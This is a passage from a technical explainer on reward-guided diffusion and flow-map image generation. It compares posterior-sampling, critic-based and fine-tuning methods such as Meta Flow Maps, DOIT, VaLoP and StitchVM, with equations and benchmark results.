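Guidance still takes a lot of compute. With 50 outer steps, 16 posterior samples at each and 6 inner steps per sample, it adds 4,800 network evaluations per image. Computing the weighted-gradient estimate also requires backpropagating through every inner step, which takes a lot of memory.

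### Meta Flow Maps: learning to skip the inner steps

A flow map is a network that jumps along the path of a differential equation in one evaluation instead of following it in small steps. An ordinary flow map takes each noisy state to a single clean image, so it cannot represent the posterior. Meta Flow Maps (Potaptchik et al., January 2026) addresses this by giving the network the noisy state x_t as an extra input. The network then jumps along the inner equation, from fresh noise to a posterior sample.

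Training from data needs no rollouts. It noises a clean image twice, independently, to get the state x_t and a point on the inner path. The clean image is a sample from the posterior given x_t, so it provides a valid target for the inner velocity. Another loss makes long jumps agree with short ones. If a pretrained flow model is available, the GLASS formula can provide the inner velocity instead.

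For ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the team fine-tuned an existing flow map, increasing its size from 675 to 683 million parameters. Ordinary image generation got somewhat worse, with FID rising from 2.16 to 3.72 with one step and from 1.51 to 1.97 with four, but the model can draw posterior samples in one evaluation. These samples had a better FID than those from GLASS Flows at every noise level and computing budget tested, and they gave better value estimates. The gap was widest at a single evaluation.

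With a perfectly trained map, the weighted-gradient and mean-difference estimates both converge to ∇V_t. The paper also bounds the error in the final distribution. With L sampling steps and k posterior samples at each, and under regularity conditions,

W_2 ≤ C(1/√L + 1/k) and KL ≤ C(1/L + 1/k)

where both measure the distance between the sampler's output and the tilted distribution, and W_2 is the Wasserstein distance. The constant C grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The bound therefore describes how quickly errors shrink but doesn't say how many samples an image model needs.

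The best-known result comes from using three preference rewards to steer the ImageNet model towards photographs of tabby cats. With one posterior sample per step, weighted-gradient guidance got a higher average reward than the best of 1,000 ordinary samples, using less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. It also did better than DPS relative to the compute used. Steering with one reward did not lower the scores from the other two, which makes it less likely that the method simply exploited a flaw in one reward model.

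But with one sample, the method follows the plain value's gradient. The result shows that scoring a realistic sample instead of a blurry average helps, but it doesn't test whether the soft value helps. Reward kept rising with more samples per step, up to 32. This may be partly because the estimate moved towards the soft value and partly because it became less noisy, and an average reward can't separate the two effects.

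### Diamond Maps: a trained version and a reweighted one

In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed nearly the same idea at about the same time. Their Posterior Diamond Map, distilled from GLASS Flows, also samples the posterior in one step. They prove that the weighted-gradient estimate converges to ∇V_t as the number of samples grows. On training time, they cite earlier work in which distilling a large model into a flow map took several hours on eight A100 GPUs.

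They also use the same network to take a single denoising step. Stopping the inner jump early and merging the inner state with x_t gives a sample of a less noisy state, with the correct transition probabilities. Jumping to a clean image and adding noise again would be equivalent with a perfect network, but a trained one makes larger errors on longer jumps, and stopping early gave much better images on faces. These single steps make the map useful for the search and resampling methods that need many random transitions.

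On 32-fold image enlargement, extra denoising steps soon stopped helping, but extra posterior samples kept improving the results. The Posterior Diamond Map also had a better trade-off between compute and quality than DPS.

The team's second design, the Weighted Diamond Map, uses an ordinary flow map with no further training. It adds some noise to x_t and lets the flow map carry the result to a clean image. Repeating this with different noise gives different images, but they do not follow the posterior of x_t. The method corrects for this with importance weights. One factor in the weights is the probability of the state given the clean image, proportional to

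exp(−‖x_t − a_t x_0‖²/(2b_t²))

and the others come from the added noise and the model's score. With the full weights, and matching corrections to the gradients, this estimate also converges to ∇V_t.

In the text-to-image experiments, Holderrieth and colleagues weighted the samples by reward alone, because the correction terms in the full weights grow with the number of dimensions and outweighed the reward. They also rescaled each gradient term to the same length and, at the end, returned the highest-reward image from all the lookaheads. The proof does not cover this version, which has no clear target temperature.

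It does work well as an optimiser. The team guided with four preference models and measured GenEval separately:

| Base model and method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| SANA-Sprint, best-of-N | 0.79 | 15 |
| SANA-Sprint, Weighted Diamond Map | 0.83 | 10 |
| FLUX flow map | 0.57 | 11 |
| FLUX flow map, one deterministic lookahead | 0.74 | 46 |
| FLUX flow map, best-of-N | 0.75 | 703 |
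| FLUX flow map, Weighted Diamond Map | 0.79 | 483 |

On FLUX, most of the improvement comes from guidance with a single deterministic lookahead. Averaging over 64 random lookaheads at each of ten guided steps adds another 0.05 and takes about ten times as long. Giving the deterministic method more steps made it worse beyond a certain point, so adding steps doesn't replace the extra samples.

### DOIT: differentiating the next step

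Training a posterior sampler is worthwhile if many users will apply many rewards to the same model. Otherwise, it may be simpler to get the gradient from the existing sampler. DOIT (Zhu et al., February 2026) uses ordinary random rollouts and does not differentiate the reward or the whole rollout.

It relies on the fact that x_t affects the ending only through the next state. Differentiating the one-step recursion for h therefore gives

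∇h_t(x_t) = E[h_0(x_0) ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) | x_t]

where the gradient is with respect to x_t. The transition is a Gaussian with a known mean μ(x_t) and variance σ_t², so its log-density is easy to differentiate. Dividing by h_t turns this into another difference of means:

∇V_t(x_t)/β = J^T (E*[x_{t−1} | x_t] − μ(x_t))/σ_t²

Here J is the derivative of μ. The estimate uses the difference between the average first move of successful rollouts and that of all rollouts. As with the other mean difference, an estimate from a single rollout is zero on average.

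DOIT estimates the soft value's gradient, but usually for a target other than exponential tilting. Zhu and colleagues mainly set h_0 to 1 if the final reward passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They use a rejection argument to extend the method to exponential tilting when the reward is bounded.

Two biases remain. The first comes from dividing one sample average by another, and it shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The second arises because DOIT sets a minimum value for the denominator, since dividing by a value near zero would make the correction extremely large. This minimum weakens guidance in states from which success is rare. If none of the rollouts passes the threshold, the correction is zero and the sampler takes an ordinary step, although this is where guidance is most needed.

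The gradient estimate is also noisy. The first move is random with standard deviation σ_t in each coordinate, and dividing by σ_t² leaves noise of about 1/σ_t per rollout, so shorter steps require more rollouts. The basic algorithm runs a new batch of complete rollouts at every step, which is more practical for a robot's action, which has few dimensions, than for an image. The team tested DOIT on D4RL, a standard set of control tasks with recorded data, and reports better results than earlier methods. They also prove that, with high probability, the output is close to the target distribution when the gradient estimates are accurate.

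### LiDAR: reusing one set of finished images

DOIT draws new rollouts from every noisy state. LiDAR, from Kim and colleagues in February 2026, generates a set of finished images once per prompt, scores them and uses them at all noise levels. This is possible because Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each image up to a constant. For an image x^i in the set, the weight at x_t is

w_i ∝ exp(−‖x_t − a_t x^i‖²/(2b_t²))

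and the tilted weight w*_i is proportional to w_i exp(r_i/β). Both sets of weights sum to one. The k-sample formula then becomes V̂_t = β log Σ w_i exp(r_i/β), with gradient

∇V̂_t(x_t)/β = (a_t/b_t²) Σ (w*_i − w_i) x^i

This is the mean-difference formula with the reweighted images in place of fresh posterior samples. The gradient moves the noisy state toward images with high rewards and away from those with low rewards. No step requires backpropagation, and the reward model runs only on the original set of images.

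LiDAR estimates the soft value from sampled images. If the images come from the pretrained model, the estimate converges to the soft value as their number grows. To save time, Kim and colleagues generate the images in few steps, sometimes only three, so the estimate converges to the soft value of that cruder sampler instead. The crude images affect only the correction, because the full sampler still supplies the ordinary score. Even so, the combination does not exactly target the tilted distribution.

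A finite set causes a larger problem in high dimensions. Squared distances between images add up over thousands of coordinates, so one image can take nearly all the weight long before the true posterior narrows. The correction then disappears if the same image dominates both sets of weights, or points from one image to another if the reward changes which image dominates.

Even so, the method can be efficient. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Kim and colleagues matched the GenEval score of a recent gradient-guidance method in less than a ninth of the time. This comparison didn't measure how close the samples were to the tilted distribution.

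### VaLoP: evaluating the value one step ahead

VaLoP, published in October 2026, doesn't average over samples. It starts from a network that predicts the reward of a clean image from a noisy one, such as the stitched value model. Kim observes that such a network is least accurate at high noise, as is the posterior-mean estimate, so VaLoP evaluates it at a less noisy state:

1. Take one deterministic step from x_t to a lookahead state x_s, where s is 0.6t in the image experiments.
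2. Compute the gradient of the learned value at x_s.
3. Multiply it by the transpose of the step's derivative, which gives the gradient with respect to x_t.

The last operation takes one backward pass through the diffusion model. The method is ordinary guidance with a learned value when s = t, and it is DPS when s = 0 and the value network equals the reward on clean images.

VaLoP targets the plain value, which leaves out the exponential, so even a perfect version would overshoot at small β as plain-value guidance does. Two other errors depend on the lookahead. The first is the value network's error at x_s, which arises partly because its training images differ from the generator's. Kim proves an upper bound on the part caused by this difference, and the bound gets tighter as s falls. The second comes from replacing all the possible states at level s with a single one. It is zero at s = t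 and grows into the full DPS error at s = 0. An intermediate s balances the two, and guidance with the preference model HPSv2 worked best with s between 0.6t and 0.8t.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, VaLoP raised the HPSv2 score from 0.286 without guidance to 0.382. DPS reached 0.361 and the stitched value model 0.366. VaLoP took 30 seconds per image, compared with 54 for DPS and 18 for the stitched model. A faster variant trains a small network to predict the effect of the backward pass. This effect depends on the generator and not on the reward, so one network works for several rewards. The variant reached 0.387 in 15 seconds per image.

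In an ablation with a single random seed, guidance without a lookahead scored 0.358. Using the gradient at the lookahead state without converting it back to x_t scored 0.365, and the full method scored 0.382, so most of the gain came from the conversion. In all the image experiments, VaLoP takes only the direction from this calculation and sets the size of each step using the stitched model's gradient, or a fitted approximation to it. The scores are therefore evidence that the method finds a better direction, but whether the plain value gives the right strength is untested.

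## Learned value functions and critics

VaLoP relies on a network that scores a noisy state directly, as classifier guidance did earlier. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a network a critic. Training a critic takes time up front, but computing each value then takes one network evaluation, with no rollouts and no predicted clean image to score. Whether the critic outputs the soft value depends on its training target.

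### What each training target converges to

A critic trains on pairs of a noisy state x_t and a clean sample x_0. The pairs can come from running the pretrained model's stochastic sampler and recording its states, or from adding noise to clean training images. If the model matches its data, x_0 follows the denoising posterior in both cases. Pairs from a deterministic sampler don't work, because each x_t leads to only one x_0, and the network would learn the reward of that sample instead of an average over the posterior.

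Suppose the network f minimises the squared error against some target Y. At a given x_t,

E[(f(x_t) − Y)² | x_t] = (f(x_t) − E[Y | x_t])² + Var(Y | x_t)

The variance doesn't depend on f, so the best prediction is the conditional mean E[Y | x_t]. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the choice of Y determines what the critic learns.

If Y = exp(r(x_0)/β), its conditional mean is the h-function, and β times the logarithm of the h-function is the soft value. Uehara and colleagues call this Monte Carlo regression in their tutorial.

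If Y = r(x_0), the conditional mean is the plain value, which omits the exponential average. More data can't correct this, and neither can exponentiating the network's output, because that output already estimates an average of the rewards.

Soft Q-learning computes its target from the next state instead of the final sample. The target is Y = exp(V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/β), where V̂_{t−1} is the current estimate one step closer to the clean sample. Fitting a network to its own estimates is called bootstrapping. The conditional mean is now E[exp(V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/β) | x_t], which equals h_t by the soft Bellman recursion if V̂_{t−1} is exact. Since V_0 is the known reward, exactness carries over from level 0 to level 1, and so on up to T.

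The argument needs that starting point because any constant function satisfies the recursion at every step, so a critic trained without the reward could converge to a constant. (The tutorial's pseudocode for soft Q-learning doesn't list the reward as an input, and it ends by taking the logarithm of something that is already a value. Both look like mistakes.) The tutorial fits all noise levels together, using the previous round's estimates as targets. Information about the reward then moves back one step per round, so a 50-step sampler needs about 50 rounds.

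In return, the targets are less noisy. In the bicycle example at β = 0.25, denoising passes through state U or state W. From pure noise, exp(r/β) has a mean of 163 and a standard deviation of 647. The bootstrapped target, the h-function at U or W, has the same mean but a standard deviation of 303, because it averages over the endings of each state.

### Exponential targets at small temperatures

In the same example, the rewards are only 0, 1 and 2, but at β = 0.1 the values of exp(r/β) are 1, about 22,000 and about 485 million. A training batch that includes image C therefore produces an enormous gradient, while a batch without image C contains no information about it.

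Subtracting the highest reward first keeps every target at or below 1 and shifts the soft value only by a constant. But at β = 0.1 the three targets become 2 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1, so a network that outputs zero for every state that can't reach image C has almost no training error. Its soft values at those states are useless, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The squared error is also on the wrong scale. At β = 0.25, the h-function is 770 at W and 12 at U. Underestimating it by 10 lowers the soft value by about 0.003 at W but by almost 0.5 at U. The loss penalises both errors equally, so training favours accuracy at states with high values.

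Regressing the reward avoids these problems because the targets stay between 0 and 2 at any temperature. The same plain-value critic can also be used at every β, whereas a network trained on exp(r/β) works for only one. These are good practical reasons to use the plain value, but the resulting error is largest at small β, where the exponential targets are hardest to fit.

### Contrastive energy prediction

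Contrastive energy prediction can recover the soft value without a squared-error loss. It compares several samples with one another instead of predicting a number for each. Cheng Lu and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded data.

Draw K clean samples from the pretrained distribution, with K at least 2, and add noise to bring them all to level t. The critic f assigns each noisy state a share

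q_i = exp(f(x_t^i)/β) / Σ_j exp(f(x_t^j)/β)

and training minimises the weighted cross-entropy

L = −Σ_i exp(r(x_0^i)/β) log q_i

Given the noisy states, each weight exp(r(x_0^i)/β) has mean h_t(x_t^i), so the expected loss is −Σ_i h_t(x_t^i) log q_i. This is smallest when each share q_i is proportional to h_t(x_t^i). Setting f = V_t achieves this for every batch, and so does V_t plus any constant. The constant can differ between noise levels but doesn't depend on x_t, so ∇f equals ∇V_t, the gradient used in guidance. This result holds for every K ≥ 2.

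The exponential weights are still there, so rare high rewards still dominate. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch keeps them all below 1, but it changes the answer when K is finite. In the earlier example, one state always ends with a reward of 1, and the other, which has the higher soft value, ends with 0 or 2 with equal probability. With K = 2, β = 1 and normalised weights, the uncertain state gets 27% of the weight when it ends with 0 and 73% when it ends with 2, an average of 50%. The critic then ranks the two states equally, as the plain value does.

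### The errors that replace the Jensen gap

A critic trained perfectly on the right target has no Jensen gap. Real networks have other errors, whose size depends on the training rather than on the curvature of the reward.

A learned critic's approximation error matters more for guidance than for ranking, because guidance uses the critic's gradient and ranking uses only its values. The training loss penalizes errors in the predicted value but does not directly limit errors in the gradient. For example, if the critic's error is 0.01 sin(100x), its values are never wrong by more than 0.01, but its gradient can be wrong by as much as 1.

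Bootstrapping adds another, because each level inherits the mistakes of the level below. The Bellman error is the amount by which an estimate fails the one-step recursion:

V̂_t(x_t) − β log E[exp(V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/β) | x_t]

If this is 0.01 at every state and level, the values at the noisiest level of a 50-step sampler are too high by 0.5. Random errors also bias the values upward. When V̂_{t−1} has independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s across the possible next states, averaging the exponentials raises the result by s²/(2β). With s = 0.1 and β = 0.25, that is 0.02 per step, or 1.0 over 50 steps if every level adds fresh errors of this size. Monte Carlo regression has noisier targets, but an error at one noise level doesn't affect the next.

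The last problem is coverage. A critic is trained on noisy states in proportion to how often the pretrained model visits them, but the tilted sampler visits them in different proportions. In the bicycle example, the pretrained model passes through W in 20% of runs and the tilted sampler in 94%, so most of the critic's training examples come from U even though it is used mostly at W.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the combined effect of the critic's errors. Let p̂ be the output distribution of a sampler whose transitions are the pretrained ones multiplied by exp(V̂/β) and normalised exactly. If the reward lies between −R and R, then

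TV(p̂, p*) ≤ ½ exp(2R/β) · (1/β) · √(Σ_t E[(V̂_t − V_t)²])

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. The expectation is over the noisy states the pretrained model visits. The exponential factor accounts for the coverage problem, since tilting can make a state up to exp(2R/β) times as common as it was under the pretrained model.

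With R = 1, 50 noise levels and a typical error of 0.01 at each, the bound is 0.26 at β = 1. At β = 0.25 it is over 400, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. To guarantee a distance of 0.1 at that temperature, the typical error would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is a worst case and real samplers may do far better, but the theorem guarantees little about strong alignment with a learned value.

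Madhow and colleagues also show how to sample from p̂ without adding more error. At each step, the sampler proposes a next state from the pretrained model and accepts it with probability exp((V̂ − R)/β), trying again after each rejection. This can take a huge number of proposals, so their method learns a lower threshold for each state, which introduces a small, adjustable error. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, it aligned samples about as well as best-of-N with a seventh of the model calls. Even an exact sampler would draw from p̂, so any error in the critic would remain.

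Different training data can improve coverage. Uehara and colleagues allow the noisy states in the regression to come from any distribution, so a guided sampler can supply them. The pretrained model must still finish denoising from each state. If the guided sampler does this instead, the critic learns the guided sampler's value function rather than the pretrained model's.

### Critics of the current model

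Actor-critic methods use that other function. They train a generator, the actor, together with a critic that predicts how well the generator will do from its current state. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual result to determine whether a particular step turned out better or worse than expected.

Let q be the current, partly fine-tuned sampler. A critic that includes the KL penalty estimates

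V_t^q(x_t) = E_q[r(x_0) − β × (the KL divergences from the pretrained transitions over the remaining steps) | x_t]

The algebra that identified the tilted distribution as the maximiser also applies to the paths from x_t onwards, and it gives

V_t(x_t) − V_t^q(x_t) = β KL(q(path | x_t) ‖ p*(path | x_t))

So this critic never exceeds the soft value, and equals it if and only if the current sampler follows the optimal kernels from x_t onwards. At the start of fine-tuning, q is the pretrained model, so the penalties are zero and the critic equals the plain value. In the bicycle example at β = 0.25, the correct critic at W starts at 0.95 and would rise to the soft value of 1.66 if training fully succeeded.

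Many critics leave out the penalty and predict only the reward. Such a critic also starts at 0.95, but at the optimum it reaches 1.97, well above the soft value. The gap is β times the sampler's divergence from the pretrained model, so the two agree at the optimum only if every ending of x_t has the same reward.

A critic of the current model is therefore right for training that model but not for steering the pretrained one. Early in training it resembles the plain value, and later it estimates the reward expected when a better sampler completes the run.

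Ding and colleagues train a critic of this kind in CGPO, their method for robot control. As the robot acts, a memory stores each situation, action, immediate reward and next situation. The critic learns to predict the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next situation's value. The current diffusion policy chooses the next action for that estimate, so old data can train a critic of the current policy.

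The critic scores finished actions, so it serves as the reward r in guidance. Ding and colleagues considered a critic that accepts noisy actions but rejected it, because it would have to be accurate at every noise level and because training it alongside a changing policy would make the critic and policy depend on each other.

For each stored situation, the sampler produces one guided action, and the policy learns to denoise towards it. The team prefers this to choosing the best of several candidates because, as a policy improves, its candidates become more alike and their critic scores barely differ. To limit overestimation, the method uses several networks to predict the distribution of future returns and discards the highest predicted quantiles before averaging. Because there is no fixed pretrained policy, the critic has no fixed soft value to approach.

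Fine-tuning also uses critics to evaluate noisy images. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes two uses in PPO-style training, a family of methods that makes a model's better samples more likely while limiting the size of each update. The critic can give feedback at each denoising step, which helps identify the steps that improved the sample. It can also reduce the variance of policy-gradient updates, which would otherwise be very high.

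### StitchVM: converting a reward model

A critic for images has to recognise whatever the reward model recognises, but through noise. Preference and text-matching models learned from enormous datasets, and repeating that training on noisy images for each new reward and generator would be expensive. StitchVM, the method introduced in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, reuses both existing networks:

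V̂(x_t) = r_{≥j}(s(u_{≤i}(x_t)))

Here u_{≤i} is the diffusion model up to layer i, which can already process noisy latents. r_{≥j} is the reward model from layer j onwards, and s is a small stitching layer between them.

The method places the joint between layers that already carry similar information. To find them, it takes 200 clean images and adds noise to each. For each pair of layers, it records the diffusion features of the noisy images in a matrix F and the features that would normally enter layer j of the reward model, computed from the clean images, in a matrix G. It then finds the linear map W that minimizes the squared error ‖WF − G‖². This is ordinary least squares with solution W = GF⁺, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, so testing many pairs takes little compute. The method uses the pair with the smallest error as the joint.

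This search rules out bad joints better than it ranks good ones. StitchVM trained stitched models across the whole grid of layers for CLIP and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Joints beyond CLIP's early layers had about ten times the fitting error of earlier joints, and even after training their retrieval accuracy was below 5%, compared with around 49% for the earlier ones. Among the early layers, fitting error was a poor predictor of final accuracy. The automatic choice, with four diffusion blocks, scored 48.3%, compared with 49.7% for the best. StitchVM therefore searches only the first four blocks of a reward model.

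Training then starts from W. The stitching layer consists of that linear map, a resizing step and a small correction initialized to zero. The method adds noise to unlabelled images, scores the clean versions with the original reward model, and fine-tunes the stitching layer and the retained part of the reward model to predict those scores. The diffusion layers stay frozen. Adapting CLIP on one GH200 GPU takes about 10 hours at 512 × 512 pixels, including 0.7 hours for the search, and about 24.5 hours at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

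### Why StitchVM learns the plain value

StitchVM's stated loss is the squared error against r(x_0), which the plain value minimises. The team chose the plain value over the soft value because training was more stable, but the paper gives no results for the soft version.

StitchVM's losses suggest a further reason. For CLIP and HPSv2, the reward is an inner product between an image embedding and a text embedding, and StitchVM trains the network to reproduce the image embedding. The plain value is the inner product of the average image embedding and the text embedding, so one network can serve every prompt. The soft value averages exp(r/β), which depends on the whole distribution of image embeddings and on the prompt, so it can't be computed from the average embedding alone.

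Matching embeddings doesn't give exactly the plain value either. The loss scales both embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, so its best prediction is the direction of the average embedding, stretched to full length. If a noisy state has two equally likely endings whose embeddings are 60 degrees apart, their average has length 0.87, and a positive score comes out 15% above the plain value. The inflation grows as the endings become more varied, so it can change how states rank. (StitchVM also matches the features of individual image patches, which may shift the result somewhat.)

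The training images, which come from AVA, a set of photographs with aesthetic ratings, and HPDv2, a preference dataset, also define the average. The diffusion layers receive an empty prompt during training, so the critic learns an average over all images that could have produced x_t when noised, even though the generator uses a prompt that may rule most of them out. This difference should matter most at high noise, where x_t reveals little about the image and most of the information comes from the prompt.

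### How accurate is StitchVM?

The paper tests whether stitched models keep the abilities of the original reward models as noise increases. These are its results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the noise level b_t running from 0 to 1:

| Test | Original, clean | b_t = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: finding the right caption | 57.9% | 56.2% | 52.5% | 32.5% | 3.7% |
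| HPSv2: agreeing with human preferences | 83.3% | 81.9% | 80.9% | 78.9% | 74.7% |
| Aesthetic score: rank correlation with ratings | 0.618 | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.538 | 0.369 |

The diffusion layers make a large difference. A version without them, which fed the noisy latent straight into CLIP's later layers, found the right caption 38.9% of the time at b_t = 0.25 and 2.8% of the time at 0.75. The approach also works for much larger reward models built on language models. A stitched HPSv3 agreed with human preferences 84.5% of the time at b_t = 0.5, compared with 85.5% for the original.

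These tests measure whether a noisy picture can still be matched with the caption or rating of the particular clean picture it came from, not how close the critic is to the true soft value. Even an exact value function would do worse at high noise, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. The decline in the table therefore reflects both the critic's errors and the information destroyed by noise.

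The paper doesn't compare its predictions with average rewards over rollouts, for either the plain or the soft value. Instead, it relies on the expansion for small rewards, and acknowledges that the difference between the two values is largest at high noise. Reference values like those in the GLASS Flows experiments would make a direct test possible.

### What the critic improves

DPS no longer backpropagates through the whole denoiser when StitchVM replaces the posterior-mean estimate. The 3.7-fold speed-up mentioned earlier was for the aesthetic reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where sampling time fell from 54.2 to 14.7 seconds per image and peak memory fell from 54.3 to 23.4 GB. With HPSv2 as the reward, the speed-up was 3.2-fold and the HPSv2 score rose from 0.335 to 0.348. ImageReward, which neither method optimised, rose from 0.96 to 1.22.

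The team tuned the guidance strength separately for each method and reported the setting with the best average score. These results suggest that the critic's gradient points in a more useful direction than the DPS gradient, but they can't show whether the critic's gradient is the right size.

The paper also adds StitchVM to FK steering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo. With four samples in parallel and HPSv2 as the reward, the GenEval scores were:

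| Model | Unguided | Best-of-4 | FK steering | FK steering with StitchVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

StitchVM has a narrower role here than the table might suggest. During roughly the first 40% of denoising, the sampler draws two possible next states for each sample and keeps the one that the critic scores higher. Resampling across the batch still uses the standard weights, so the gains come from extra selection that takes little compute, much as in SVDD. Because the weights don't correct for keeping the better candidate, the combination no longer converges to the tilted distribution as the number of samples grows.

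However, it increases reward with relatively little compute. On FLUX, eight samples with six candidates each matched the HPSv2 score of ordinary FK steering with 14 samples, using a third less compute. A critic built on the Medium model could also guide the Large model, giving a GenEval score of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the Large model's own critic.

StitchVM speeds up fine-tuning by stopping sampling at a noisy state during training and using the critic's score in place of the final reward. The experiments covered DiffusionNFT, which trains a model towards its high-reward samples and away from its low-reward ones, and DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the last few denoising steps. All runs used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a combined CLIP and HPSv2 reward, and were evaluated by scoring finished images with the original reward models.

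With the critic, DiffusionNFT took 84.7 GPU-hours instead of 191.5 and scored almost the same. DRaFT saved less time but gained more quality. Its GenEval score rose from 0.53 to 0.69 for the version that normally backpropagates through one step, and from 0.66 to 0.71 for the three-step version. Ordinary DRaFT gives little direct signal to the noisy early steps, where composition takes shape, but the critic supplies that signal.

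For DiffusionNFT with 25 denoising steps, stopping the run between steps 12 and 17 gave the best balance of speed and quality, while stopping between steps 2 and 12 was consistently worse. This is consistent with the critic being least informative at high noise. The critic also stays fixed while the generator changes, so it keeps estimating the score of an ordinary image reached from each state, rather than the score of the image the improving generator would produce from it.

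## Fine-tuning updates as estimates of the value gradient

Fine-tuning trains the network to make the correction that guidance would otherwise add each time the sampler runs. If training succeeds, the network outputs the pretrained score plus ∇V_t/β at every noisy state. The ordinary sampler then draws from the tilted distribution without a reward model, extra samples or a backward pass.

The training signal still has to estimate ∇V_t, which is no easier to compute than before. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) shows that more than a dozen fine-tuning methods minimise versions of the same loss. The methods come from reinforcement learning, control theory or direct backpropagation, but they differ mainly in how they estimate ∇V_t.

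### The common loss

Consider one denoising step, and let g be the gradient of the value at the next state. Moving the mean of the step from μ_ref to μ_θ raises the expected value by about g·(μ_θ − μ_ref). It also adds a KL penalty of β‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ_t²). Completing the square turns the penalty minus the gain into

(β/(2σ_t²)) ‖μ_θ − (μ_ref + σ_t² g/β)‖² + constant

So the best update is a regression towards the shifted mean. Since the mean is a linear function of the score, this is also a regression on the score. The general form is

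L = E[C_1(t) (‖s_θ − (s_ref + Ψ_t)‖² + C_2(t) ‖s_θ − s_old‖²)]

Here s_θ is the score being trained, s_ref is the pretrained score, and s_old is the score before the current round of updates. Ψ_t is an estimate of ∇V_t/β, multiplied by a weight w_t that many methods set by hand.

If the network can fit every noise level separately, C_1 only changes how fast each level learns. The C_2 term slows training but disappears once the network stops changing. So Ψ_t, including its weight w_t, determines what the network converges to.

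Because the loss is a squared error, the network learns the average of Ψ_t at each state. Random errors in the estimates therefore cancel over many training samples, but the network also learns any bias in them. This makes noisy estimators more useful for training than for guidance, where each estimate directly moves a sample.

| Method | Source of the gradient estimate | Differentiable reward needed? |
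|---|---|---|
| ReFL, VGG-Flow | Reward of the posterior mean at x_t | Yes |
| SQDF, residual ∇-DB | Reward of the posterior mean at x_{t−1} | Yes |
| DRaFT | Reward of the finished image, differentiated through the rollout | Yes |
| Adjoint Matching | The same, with the KL penalties included | Yes |
| DDPO, DPOK, GRPO variants | Reward of the finished image times the injected noise | No |

### The posterior mean at the current or next step

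ReFL and VGG-Flow use the same approximation as DPS. VGG-Flow backpropagates to x_t, which keeps the covariance factor in the DPS gradient. ReFL treats x_t as a constant and differentiates only through the network's output, so it drops that factor, as backward guidance does.

Residual ∇-DB and SQDF first take one random denoising step and then score the clean image predicted from x_{t−1}. One step removes little of the bias. In the quadratic example with a pretrained distribution of N(0, 2), reducing b_t² from 2 to 1.8 lowers the overshoot factor only from 3 to 2.9.

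These methods typically reduce w_t at high noise, where the posterior mean is least reliable. VGG-Flow, for example, multiplies its reward gradient by (1 − t)², which is 0.01 at t = 0.9. This limits the effect of a bad estimate, but the model also learns very little about the reward at the noisy steps, which determine composition.

### SQDF's discount and consistency model

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, give a different reason for reducing the weight. They argue that early denoising steps have little influence on the final image, so they should get less credit for its reward. Their method, SQDF, multiplies the reward by γ^(t−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

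Discounting changes the soft value. The discounted value Q of moving from x_t to x_{t−1} no longer has a simple closed form, but Kang and colleagues bound it on both sides:

β log E[exp(γ^(t−1) r/β) | x_{t−1}] ≤ Q ≤ γ^(t−1) β log E[exp(r/β) | x_{t−1}]

The upper bound is the ordinary soft value times the discount, γ^(t−1). The lower bound instead uses the soft value at a higher temperature, β/γ^(t−1), with the same discount. Replacing x_0 with the posterior mean turns both bounds into γ^(t−1) r(x̂_0), which is what SQDF uses. The bounds agree because the posterior-mean estimate is the same at every temperature, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

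The discounted optimum is also no longer the tilted distribution, because the intermediate values don't cancel along the path. In the bicycle example at β = 0.25, discounting with γ = 0.5 reduces how often the sampler goes to state W from 94% to 67%, and reduces image C's share of the output from 91% to 65%.

Lee and colleagues doubt the argument about credit, because the noisy steps largely determine an image's overall content. They point out that Flow-GRPO-Fast, which trains only on steps with high to medium noise, does better than the version trained on all steps. They see the discount as a way to suppress the estimator's error, which seems the better explanation.

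To address that error, SQDF also replaces the posterior mean with the output of a consistency model, which, like a flow map, maps a noisy state to the end of its deterministic path. The reward model then scores something close to a real image.

This is the endpoint of one path rather than an average, although Kang and colleagues describe it as a more accurate posterior mean. In the two-peaked example, the posterior mean at x_t = 0.5 is 0.46, while the deterministic path ends at +1. If +1 has a reward of 1 and −1 a reward of 0, this estimate is 1 at every positive state and 0 at every negative one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, although the exact soft value rises smoothly. Using a consistency model avoids scoring implausible images but leaves out the other possible endpoints.

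In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. DDPO, which doesn't use reward gradients, couldn't reach a comparable aesthetic score. Kang and colleagues report that SQDF optimised the reward with smaller losses in alignment and diversity. SQDF can also reuse noisy states from a replay buffer, because its loss applies at any x_t.

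### Differentiating the whole rollout

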